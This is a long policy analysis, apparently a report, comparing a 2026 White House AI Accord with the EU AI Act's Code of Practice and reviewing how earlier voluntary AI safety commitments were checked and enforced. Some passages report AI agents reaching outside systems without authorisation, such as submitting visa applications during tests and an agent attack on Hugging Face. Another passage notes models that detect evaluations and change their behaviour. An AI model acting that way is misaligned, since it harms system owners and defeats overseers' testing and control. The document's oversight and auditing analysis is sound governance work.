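Trump had promised to name someone to oversee the Accord. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

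The Force coordinates policy and makes recommendations. It can't fine a company, but some of its members have other powers. Ferguson's agency demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic ten days after the announcement, and Michael's department buys AI models. A request from the Force may therefore be harder to refuse than its formal role suggests.

Clayton's public demands go further than the Accord's text. MeriTalk reported that on 17 October he called incident reporting a central priority and said the Force was considering making it mandatory. He was responding partly to news that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems. He also rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy excuses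 its developer, saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

The Force has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations. Counting from the announcement, that period ends on 1 February 2027, one day after the last of the Accord's new deadlines. Clayton's group will therefore probably have to decide whether voluntary audits are enough before it can read many results. It could ask for more time, or recommend a reporting law first and advise on audits later.

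### How the EU negotiated its Code

The AI Act sets broad duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. For example, providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks" (roughly, dangers large enough to affect the whole EU market). Legislators left the details to a voluntary code.

Drafting began in September 2024 with almost 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, campaign groups and national officials. Independent experts led four working groups, collected comments and published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Developers could argue about every clause but did not control the text. They also had separate workshops with the experts, and campaigners complained that these gave developers too much influence.

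Pressure also came from outside. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance attacked Europe's "excessive regulation", according to eWeek's *US and UK Decline ‘Inclusive and Sustainable’ Paris AI Summit Declaration*. The article said the Code might be finished in May, but the experts missed that date. The Commission published the final version on 10 July, just over three weeks before the Act's duties took effect.

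The Act backed the talks with a threat. If the Code was not ready by 2 August 2025, or the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules without the companies' agreement. A company that left the talks would still have had to obey the Act, whereas a company that declined to sign the Accord faced no equivalent duty under US federal law.

### What the safety chapter requires

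The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

A signatory must write a framework describing how it will assess and manage these risks, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting it. It then examines each model for at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. It defines risk levels in advance, including at least one that its models have not reached, and may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also protect the model from theft by outsiders and its own staff.

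By the time the company releases the model, it must normally send the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for considering the release safe. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is sensible while there are few evaluators, but it gives companies less reason to help create more.

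The chapter also requires each signatory to make at least one senior manager responsible for supporting and monitoring its work on systemic risk. Other measures cover board oversight and internal checks. These measures overlap with the second and fourth layers of the Accord, but a signatory to the Code has to describe its arrangements to a regulator.

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are the most precise terms. After learning that its model was involved, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Officials could tell whether an initial report was late by comparing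 its date with the date the signatory learned of its model's involvement.

Other parts of the chapter are nearly as vague as the Accord. Companies choose their own risk levels and decide what is "acceptable", so two developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. But unlike under the Accord, each has to explain its decision to the AI Office, which can question it.

### What companies gain by signing

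A signatory can use the Code to show compliance with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance in another way, for example by explaining how its own methods compare with the Code's. The Commission warns in its guidelines that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about their work. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

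The first list of signatories had about two dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act, and that leading European companies had also asked the EU to delay its AI rules. xAI called the copyright provisions an overreach and signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

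Letting companies sign only part of the Code helped the AI Office obtain safety promises from a company that would otherwise probably have refused to sign any of it. It also let developers reject the parts they found most burdensome. The Act limits the damage because its duties apply whether or not a company signs.

Meta's refusal does not prove that the Code was too strict. The company could reject it and still do business in Europe, though it would have to do more work to prove compliance. It may have preferred that to giving regulators a detailed list of promises to check. But Meta did sign the looser Accord fourteen months later, while Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the Code, did not.

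### A year without fines, then new powers

The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office said that during that year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The delay gave companies time to build new procedures and gave the AI Office time to hire staff and read the first reports. It also meant the Commission could not penalise a developer under these rules for anything it did in those twelve months. Several generations of models can appear in a year, so the grace period was long by the industry's standards.

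The Commission can now demand documents and other information from a provider. The AI Office may start with a structured dialogue, but a company that ignores a formal request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. It can then require a company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

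The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company the size of Meta, whose 2024 revenue was about $164 billion, the maximum would be nearly $5 billion. A fine that large is unlikely for a first late report, but the possibility gives a polite request more weight.

The Act does not require the Commission to announce its requests for information, so outsiders may know little about how often it makes them. A year without public action could mean that companies are complying, that officials are negotiating in private, or that officials are doing very little.

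If a company offers to take particular measures during a dialogue about a systemic risk, the Commission can also make that offer binding. This power is especially useful in a staged strategy because officials then need no new law to punish the company if it breaks its promise. The Super Intelligence Force has no comparable power.

### The two agreements side by side

| | White House Accord | EU Code, safety chapter |
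|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Six companies and the US president | Most large Western developers, including xAI; Meta refused |
| Main promise | Controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report to the AI Office |
| Deadlines | None at first; five items dated in December 2026 | Set for frameworks, model reports and incidents |
| Who checks | Company staff, an auditor the company hires, and its board | AI Office, and outside evaluators in most cases |
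| After a breach | Embarrassment; possible action over deceptive claims | Requests for information, orders and fines under the Act |
| Leaving | A company can simply stop | A company can stop using the Code but must still obey the Act |
| Revision | Regular company meetings; a law may make sense "over time" | AI Office encourages reviews as technical standards develop |

The Code's advantages come mostly from the Act. If European legislators repealed the duties on general-purpose models, the Code's incident deadlines would still be precise, but a company could miss them with no more risk than an American signatory runs by missing a board meeting. A statute could also make the Accord's four layers enforceable, although a court would have trouble deciding what "robust" means.

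### Redrafting one clause

The promise about hacking is a good candidate for redrafting because it covers the incidents that led to the Accord. In its present form, a company will have internal controls to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The clause doesn't say whose intentions count, or what the company has to do when the controls fail. A stricter version for training and internal tests might read:

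> From 31 January 2027, before any training run or test in which a model can reach other computers, the company's chief security officer signs a list naming each outside system the model may use. The company blocks all other systems. It records every connection the model attempts, keeps the records for two years, and lets its external auditor read them at any time. If a model reaches a system that is not on the list, the company stops the run within one hour of detecting the connection and notifies the system's owner and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre within 72 hours. Every three months, the auditor tries to get past the block and sends the results to the board committee and the testing centre on the same day. If the company misses the one-hour or 72-hour deadline, or the auditor gets past the block, the company halts all runs of that type until the auditor confirms in writing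 that the fault is fixed. The testing centre publishes the date and cause of the halt.

The chief security officer is now responsible for the list, so nobody can claim that the decision belonged to another department after an incident. The records and the auditor's tests provide evidence. The consequence takes effect without a lawsuit and ends when the company fixes the fault.

The visa applications illustrate the change. The State Department's form is open to the public, so Anthropic could argue that its agents had not hacked anything, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the access was "unintended". Under the new clause, only whether the chief security officer had put that website on the list would matter. If it was not listed, Anthropic would have had to stop the run within an hour of detecting the first application, which might have prevented some of the other 19.

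The new clause's effect on the Hugging Face attack is less certain. It would have required OpenAI staff to stop the evaluation if the suspicious activity they had noticed two weeks earlier included a connection to an unlisted system.

A company could still find ways around it. The word "detecting" gives the company a reason not to look too hard, so the auditor needs the full records, not a selection. Paragraph 5 also makes a lenient auditor more attractive to the company. Officials could reduce that temptation by letting the testing centre choose the auditor from an approved list. Using a fixed list of sites also restricts the company's research, some of which requires a model to browse freely. The company could run those tests on a stored copy of the web, or negotiate a separate rule for them.

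The clause would remain a voluntary promise unless officials attached it to something enforceable. The Pentagon could, for example, put it in a contract to buy the company's models and end the contract after a second late report. But the Pentagon could not be sure of replacing the models quickly, so a smaller incentive, such as a payment for each quarter without a breach, might be more credible.

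### The case for leaving clauses vague

Negotiators often have good reasons to use loose wording. The Accord brought together companies that disagree about how dangerous AI is. Zuckerberg called it "a start" and something "the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). If officials had insisted on the redrafted clause, Meta or xAI might have refused, and the others might then have worried about taking on burdens that their rivals avoided.

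Vague terms are also faster to agree on. The EU's experts needed more than nine months to finish the Code, whereas the Accord appeared within three months of the Hugging Face attack. After an accident, a government may want companies to sign while they are still embarrassed, because the pressure may fade before lawyers can define every term.

Officials may also know too little to be precise. A detailed clause about escaped agents written in 2023 would probably have described simple programs that copy themselves, and might have missed hundreds of agents working together. A general promise can cover dangers that officials did not foresee. Precise rules also encourage companies to do only what the words require, as British drinks manufacturers did when they cut sugar to just below the threshold.

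These arguments are strongest when someone other than the signatory can later interpret the vague terms. Courts routinely apply broad terms such as "reasonable care" to new situations. The AI Office can do something similar when it asks a developer why it considered a risk acceptable. Under the Accord, each company largely interprets its own promises, so vague terms give the company freedom without giving the government much chance to learn.

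Officials can get much of the benefit of loose wording by leaving the substance open and fixing the procedure. They might let companies promise "robust" controls in September, provided that each one publishes its definition by December, an outsider reviews it by March, and a default definition applies to any company that misses the first date. Companies could sign quickly because they would not yet have accepted a particular standard. The default would have to be slightly stricter than most companies would choose, or the slowest company would gain by waiting. The meeting of 3 December set some of the dates for such a procedure but no default, so a signatory that fails to write its minimum standards by 31 January will not be bound by any.

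## Checking whether commitments are kept

The White House Accord leaves most of the checking to the companies that signed it and the auditors they hire. Outside researchers have tried to check two earlier sets of promises, made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They could usually establish what a company had published, but found it much harder to learn what the company had done and whether it had acted because of the promise.

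### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, joined in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The fullest check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators and scored each of the 16 companies 1 or 0 on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%. The whole team then settled the rest.

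Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52% in the published abstract but 53.3% in the results section of the full paper. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with four. In the first version of the study, average scores varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack their own models to find faults (red-teaming) | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they covered every listed risk |
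| Share information about risks | 50% | All had joined a forum, but only two showed that they gave the government non-public information |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies that made neither usually got full marks automatically |
| Publish reports on their models | 64% | Every company described what its models could do |
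| Research risks to society | 55% | Phrases such as "protecting children" had no agreed meaning |
| Use AI on society's greatest problems | 35% | No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged about 45%. The first group had slightly more time, but both had at least 15 months before the scoring ended. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the early signatories' businesses better. Palantir and Salesforce, for example, which signed in September, mostly sell software to other organisations, and a promise to guard the weights of a frontier model has little to do with that work.

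### How one indicator works

To protect their weights, the companies promised a "robust insider threat detection program", a system for catching employees who might steal or leak a model. Wang and colleagues asked, yes or no, whether a company had publicly shown that it ran such a programme for its models or AI services.

Anthropic got the point because its safety policy mentioned an insider risk programme. Google didn't, because it had given no clear sign of running one for its Gemini models. OpenAI didn't get the point either. The researchers' entry for OpenAI cites a press article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", which hints that the company may have had such a programme, but the researchers' rules excluded press reports.

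Small scoring decisions can noticeably change an average. In their detailed notes, the researchers gave Palantir all three points for weight security because it didn't seem to build frontier models, but in their summary table they gave it none. Full marks for one company out of 16 would add 6.25 percentage points to the average, which matches the gap between the 17% in the published paper's abstract and the 22.9% in its results section.

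### What public disclosures cannot show

A company can keep a promise without publishing evidence that it did. Suppose two companies each keep 24 of 30 promises, but one publishes evidence for 22 of them and the other for only 12. If only published evidence counts, they would score 73% and 40% despite keeping the same number of promises. The problem is worst for security, because a company has good reasons not to explain how it guards its model weights. The 17% average for security is therefore strong evidence of poor disclosure but weaker evidence of poor security.

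Disclosures can also make a company look better than it is. In mid-2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, complained in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that OpenAI's programme for rewarding people who find flaws excluded problems with its models. His broader complaint was that the promise was so loosely worded that even a programme with large gaps arguably complied. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points on this commitment, citing the company's own 2023 announcement.

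The scores also can't show what a company would have done without the promise. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, but they would have done that anyway, because customers want to know what they are buying. Early signatories scored higher than late ones, but companies that already did safety work had less to lose by signing first, so the gap doesn't show that signing changed them.

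Nearly every leading US developer signed, so there is also no good comparison group like those in the pollution studies. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report about six months after making a promise, explaining what they changed because of it. Companies would have an incentive to exaggerate, but an outsider could at least compare the claimed changes with older documents.

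### The 2023 promises since the scoring ended

The companies' promises remained in place after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but the revocation left no one in the White House interested in overseeing them. The White House had never set up a way to monitor them.

Wang and colleagues had praised Anthropic for a web page that matched each of the company's commitments to its actions. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed references to the Biden-era commitments from its transparency hub. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them and would add a section showing how its work matched them.

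The companies also said they intended to follow their promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force. California and the EU now regulate some of these issues, so a company could argue that parts of its promise have lapsed, and no official is responsible for deciding whether it is right. The scores are now two years old and cover models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both companies have since replaced several times.

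### Who delivered on the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments were easier to check because they required each company to publish a document by a deadline. In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the British government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the main promise was that each company would publish a safety framework setting out which risks it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below an intolerable level. The frameworks were due by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

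An early version of METR's online tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists eleven companies that had published a frontier AI safety policy: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Seven others had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), Nvidia had published a policy too, bringing the total to 12 of the 20 signatories. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the other eight included Mistral and all three Chinese signatories.

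Even a published framework may be incomplete. xAI met the deadline with a draft and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that date and published the new version in August 2025, a delay anyone could confirm by comparing the dates.

### How good the frameworks were

Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based partly on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

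All 12 scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them, and phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards.

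Scores are low partly because companies are measured against methods that airlines and nuclear plants have had decades to develop. Stelling and colleagues therefore calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest on governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them, where the best practices would earn 75% and the median company got 20%. Weak governance is the hardest part of a weak framework to excuse, because companies can copy a rival's reporting lines without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

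Anthropic scored 34% from SaferAI and 80% from Wang and colleagues, but the two scores measure different things. SaferAI compared the company's written policy with an ideal one, whereas Wang and colleagues checked whether it had publicly shown that it did what it promised in 2023. Neither team observed whether the company followed its policy. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that outsiders often can't tell whether developers follow their frameworks, and notes that Anthropic and G42 had promised to hire outsiders to check.

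### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a document describing its safety tests, explaining that the release was experimental. About three weeks later, it published a short model card summarizing the model's abilities and tests, followed by a more detailed one at the end of April.

In August, 60 British legislators signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined its models. It acknowledged that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release.

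The disagreement is partly about wording. The signatories promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to be open about how they carried out their commitments, but not to publish test results by release day. Google could have finished its tests in time and been slow to write them up. The critics have a stronger case on the purpose of the promise, because people were using the model for weeks before outsiders had anything to examine. Calling the release experimental is a weak defense, since an experimental model can do the same harm as a finished one if anyone can use it.

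The signatories could have avoided the argument by promising to publish a report by the day the public first gets access, whatever the company calls the release. A journalist could then check compliance quickly.

### When Anthropic rewrote its own promise

A company can also change a promise before having to keep it. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

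Anthropic argued that stopping alone could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that tests had not produced the clear danger signs it had hoped for, and that governments had been slow to act. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish roadmaps for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

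Critics replied that a promise to stop matters only when stopping is hard. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and outsiders had valued the pledge because it seemed to hold despite them. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, welcomed the new reports but worried that danger could now grow gradually without setting off an alarm at any point. Two years earlier, he had told Transformer that AI would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

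Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would achieve little. In 2024 Karnofsky suggested a similar escape clause for early if-then commitments. But if Anthropic had included that clause from the start, officials and customers would have known how little the pledge bound it in a close race. The new policy is also in tension with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which make no exception for a company that is behind its competitors. Anthropic could still comply with their wording, because each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable.

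Anthropic at least announced and explained the change. Stelling and colleagues found other revisions that weakened commitments without a clear justification. Without a log of changes, they note, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. Someone checking a promise should save a dated copy on the day the company makes it, then score the company separately against the original and current versions. A company that deletes a test from its policy and then stops running that test complies with the current version but has broken its original commitment.

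### Who could do the checking

Published documents cannot show whether a company's controls work, so somebody has to inspect the company itself. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses three conditions for holding an organisation to account. Somebody must be able to observe what it does, make it justify its conduct, and impose consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration meets all three for medical devices, since it reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, publishes summaries of its decisions and can order recalls. No American body has comparable powers over frontier AI.

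| Checker | Access | Independence | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Unreleased models, if the developer agrees | Doesn't need the company's money, but needs its cooperation and its own government's support | Depends on its political superiors |
| Paid auditor | Records and staff, within the contract | Weak if the company chooses and pays | Usually needs the company's consent |
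| Embedded evaluator | Potentially models, logs and staff every day | Depends on who pays and who can end the arrangement | Depends on the agreement |
| Journalist | Only what people and documents reveal | Strong | Strong |
| Whistleblower | Detailed, but often limited to one team | Free of the company's line, but may have a grievance | Confidentiality agreements and fear of losing a career limit it |

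Government institutes have the technical staff to test a model properly. But the American centre had stopped publishing its research by late 2026, so its findings could help only officials. Rost points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, and argues that even full access to weights and training logs doesn't solve this.

**Paid auditors** can see whether staff follow the company's procedures, but the company can replace them the next year if it dislikes their report. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), officials assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely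 that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Measuring pollution is easier than judging an AI model, but the incentive to please a client is the same. The Accord's signatories choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment.

**Embedded evaluators** are outsiders who work inside a company over a long period. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and OpenAI pledged to match it. An embedded evaluator might see a warning that staff ignored, which an annual auditor could easily miss. But evaluators may come to think like their hosts, or stay quiet to keep their access. Anyone assessing such an agreement should check whether the evaluator can publish without the company's approval and whether the company can end the agreement after a bad report.

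Journalists have no right to inspect AI companies, but they can publish what they find. In 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments what they had done to meet them, and six replied. Journalists can learn more when an insider helps. According to Transformer, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Post, "We basically failed at the process," and said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

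No scorecard based on company documents would have recorded that rushed week. But one employee may not know what other teams did, and an anonymous account is hard to confirm. A government institute or an embedded evaluator could use such an account to decide which records to request. Journalists could press the company if the official checker stayed silent.

### A scoring sheet for the Accord

The Accord's first set of deadlines ends on 31 January 2027. From 1 February, an outsider can score all six companies on the five steps they set dates for. The sheet below lists the evidence that would confirm each step and the weaker evidence a company might offer instead.

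| Step | Confirms it | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team, by 31 December | The name of its head and a written statement of its powers, including whether it can stop a release | A new name for an existing safety team |
| External auditor, by 31 December | The auditor confirms its appointment, start date and access to models and records | A statement that talks are under way, or an old contract to test one model |
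| Plan for technical controls, by 31 December | A public document with a date for each control | A list of principles |
| Minimum internal standards, by 31 January | The dated text, with results that would count as a failure; for secret parts, the auditor's confirmation | A summary that uses words such as "robust" without defining them |
| Board committee meeting, aim of 31 January | The date, the members present and confirmation that they reviewed compliance | Proof that the committee exists |

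A simple 1 or 0 would repeat a weakness of the White House study, because it would treat a silent company like one that had broken its promise. The scorer should instead give each step one of four marks:

- **Confirmed:** a document or an independent person shows that the company took the step.
- **Claimed:** only the company's own statement supports it.
- **Unknown:** the company has said nothing useful.
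- **Missed:** evidence shows that the company did not take the step in time.

A company's minimum score counts only the confirmed steps, and its maximum counts every step except the missed ones. Suppose a company has confirmed its auditor and its plan, claims to have a team, is silent about its standards, and admits that its board committee first met in March instead of January. The late meeting counts as missed, although January was only an aim, so the company's score is between 40% and 80%. Answering one more question with a document would narrow the range, which gives an honest company a reason to reply.

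The scorer should also record whether each confirmed step is new. If the imaginary company's auditor was already doing the same work before the companies signed the Accord, only the plan would be both confirmed and new. The company would then have one step out of five that the Accord might have caused, even though it had kept at least two promises.

To make the comparison fair, the scorer could send every company the same questions on 1 February, allow two weeks for answers, and publish the replies and refusals. Two people should score them separately and publish the evidence for each score, so that a company can challenge a mistake.

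The promise that models will not hack other systems needs a separate page because it has no deadline and because a lack of reported incidents proves little. Good evidence would include the auditor's attempts to get past the controls, a dated list of incidents, and confirmation from the owners of affected systems that the company warned them.

The scorer should repeat the exercise in August 2027, or sooner if a signatory releases a major model. By then the auditors should have had time to find a fault, and the scorer can check whether the company fixed it before the release or changed its standards so that the fault no longer counted.

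## Turning commitments into law, or letting them replace it

A company that passes every check on the White House Accord can still stop complying the next day, because no legislature has made the promises binding. Opinion is divided on whether voluntary promises make a law more or less likely.

The hopeful view is that companies develop a practice, officials see that it works, and legislators copy it into statute. Renée Cordes's article on self-regulation in the EU gives the example of Auto-Oil, an air pollution programme that began with pledges from car makers and later became part of EU law. The other view is that a promise removes the pressure for a law. In 1998, European car makers offered to cut carbon dioxide emissions and openly described their offer as a "complete and sufficient substitute for all new regulatory measures". The outcome of that offer is the best-documented test of both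 views.

### The European car makers' agreement, 1998 to 2009

In June 1996 EU ministers set a goal for new cars to emit an average of 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. The average in 1995 was 186 grams. The European Parliament wanted legal limits, but the European Commission preferred to negotiate with the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA). In June 1998 the Commission told Parliament that it would consider binding legislation if the talks failed, according to its *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998). A month later ACEA promised an average of 140 grams by 2008, about 25% below the 1995 level.

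The threat of a directive seems to have led carmakers to offer a larger cut. *Beyond Voluntary* (Milor, 2025) reconstructs the talks from the archives of the French carmaker PSA. In 1995 ACEA's members had agreed on a cut of only 15% by 2005, which they planned to present in private lobbying as the most the industry could manage. Milor concludes that they accepted the 1998 agreement as a lesser evil than a directive, which Parliament could have tightened.

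The terms were weaker than the headline figure suggested. The target applied to the average of all ACEA members' sales, so no single company could break the promise, and the 2003 milestone of 165 to 170 grams was only indicative. The *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999) stated that the European Commission intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the 2008 target or made too little progress, unless the causes were outside ACEA's control.

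The table compares ACEA's yearly averages, as listed in DieselNet's *EU*, with a straight line from 186 grams in 1995 to 140 in 2008.

| Year | ACEA average (g/km) | Straight line to the target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 169.2 | 168.3 | 0.9 |
| 2001 | 167.0 | 164.8 | 2.2 |
| 2002 | 164.4 | 161.2 | 3.2 |
| 2003 | 162.5 | 157.7 | 4.8 |
| 2004 | 160.7 | 154.2 | 6.5 |
| 2005 | 160.0 | 150.6 | 9.4 |
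| 2006 | 159.7 | 147.1 | 12.6 |
| 2007 | 157.0 | 143.5 | 13.5 |
| 2008 | 152.3 | 140.0 | 12.3 |

The 2003 milestone was too easy to be useful. ACEA was already inside the range in 2000, the year after the Commission endorsed the agreement. The companies beat the milestone in 2003, but they had cut an average of about 2.9 grams a year since 1995 and needed to cut 4.5 grams a year from then on. Over the next three years they managed less than 1 gram a year. A European Commission report on the 2004 figures called the growing gap "a cause of concern", but officials did not turn to legislation until February 2007.

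The European Commission's *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007) acknowledged that new cars had by then become much bigger and more powerful, and that the agreement "did not succeed". In the end ACEA delivered about 73% of the promised cut. The Japanese and Korean associations, which had an extra year, came within 3 grams of the target in 2009 but also missed it.

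### The regulation that followed

The law that replaced the agreement was looser than the original goal. Stavros Dimas, the environment commissioner, wanted car makers to reach 120 grams by 2012. According to DW's *EU Climate Goals Cut*, the Commission's final proposal set the binding limit at 130, with the remaining 10 to come from other measures such as biofuels.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars. The targets covered 65% of a manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and all of them from 2015. A manufacturer that missed its target owed €5 per car for the first gram over, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. A manufacturer that sold a million cars in 2015 and averaged 5 grams over its target would owe €235 million. From 2019 every excess gram cost €95,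 so the same miss would cost €475 million.

Waiting led to extra pollution. Over 200,000 kilometres, a car with ACEA's 2008 average emissions would produce about 2.5 tonnes more carbon dioxide than one that met the 140-gram target, assuming both performed as they did in the test. The delay also gave the industry an easier timetable, because the 130-gram limit applied in full five years after the latest date by which ministers had wanted 120 grams.

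But a law might not have passed in 1998. National governments had rejected plans for a carbon-based road tax in 1992 and 1995, and they supported the agreement. The delay after 2003 is harder to defend. *Voluntary approaches in climate policy* (2010), a study based partly on interviews with car experts, reports that the EU postponed strict legislation several times, particularly under pressure from German premium brands. Those companies sold heavier cars and had the most to lose.

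The approaching law may have achieved more than the promise did. ACEA's average fell by 4.7 grams in 2008 and 7.2 in 2009, its largest annual drops in the table's source. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) attributed the fuel-saving models that companies introduced in 2008 to the coming regulation, record oil prices and new car taxes. The recession also pushed buyers towards more efficient cars, so the regulation cannot account for the whole decline.

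Regulators did learn from the decade under the agreement. National authorities had collected emissions data for every new car under a common test, and the 2009 regulation built on that system. The regulation also fixed the agreement's two worst faults by making each company responsible for its own cars and setting a penalty in advance. The agreement helped prepare the law but also delayed it. Officials could have had the data without the delay if they had required companies to report emissions from the start and set a harder milestone for 2003.

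### What US states copied and what they bargained away

California tried to start with strict legal duties. In 2024 Scott Wiener, then a state senator, wrote SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a written safety protocol, the ability to shut their models down, and a yearly outside audit. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic said after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

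Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53.

SB 53 is much closer to what companies had already promised. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and a breach can cost up to $1 million. They can rewrite the framework, but must publish the new version within 30 days and justify any material change. The 2023 White House promises and the Seoul commitments contained nothing as firm. Before the final vote, Wiener dropped a requirement for outside audits.

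New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban and cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Hochul kept a deadline for incident reports that is shorter than California's.

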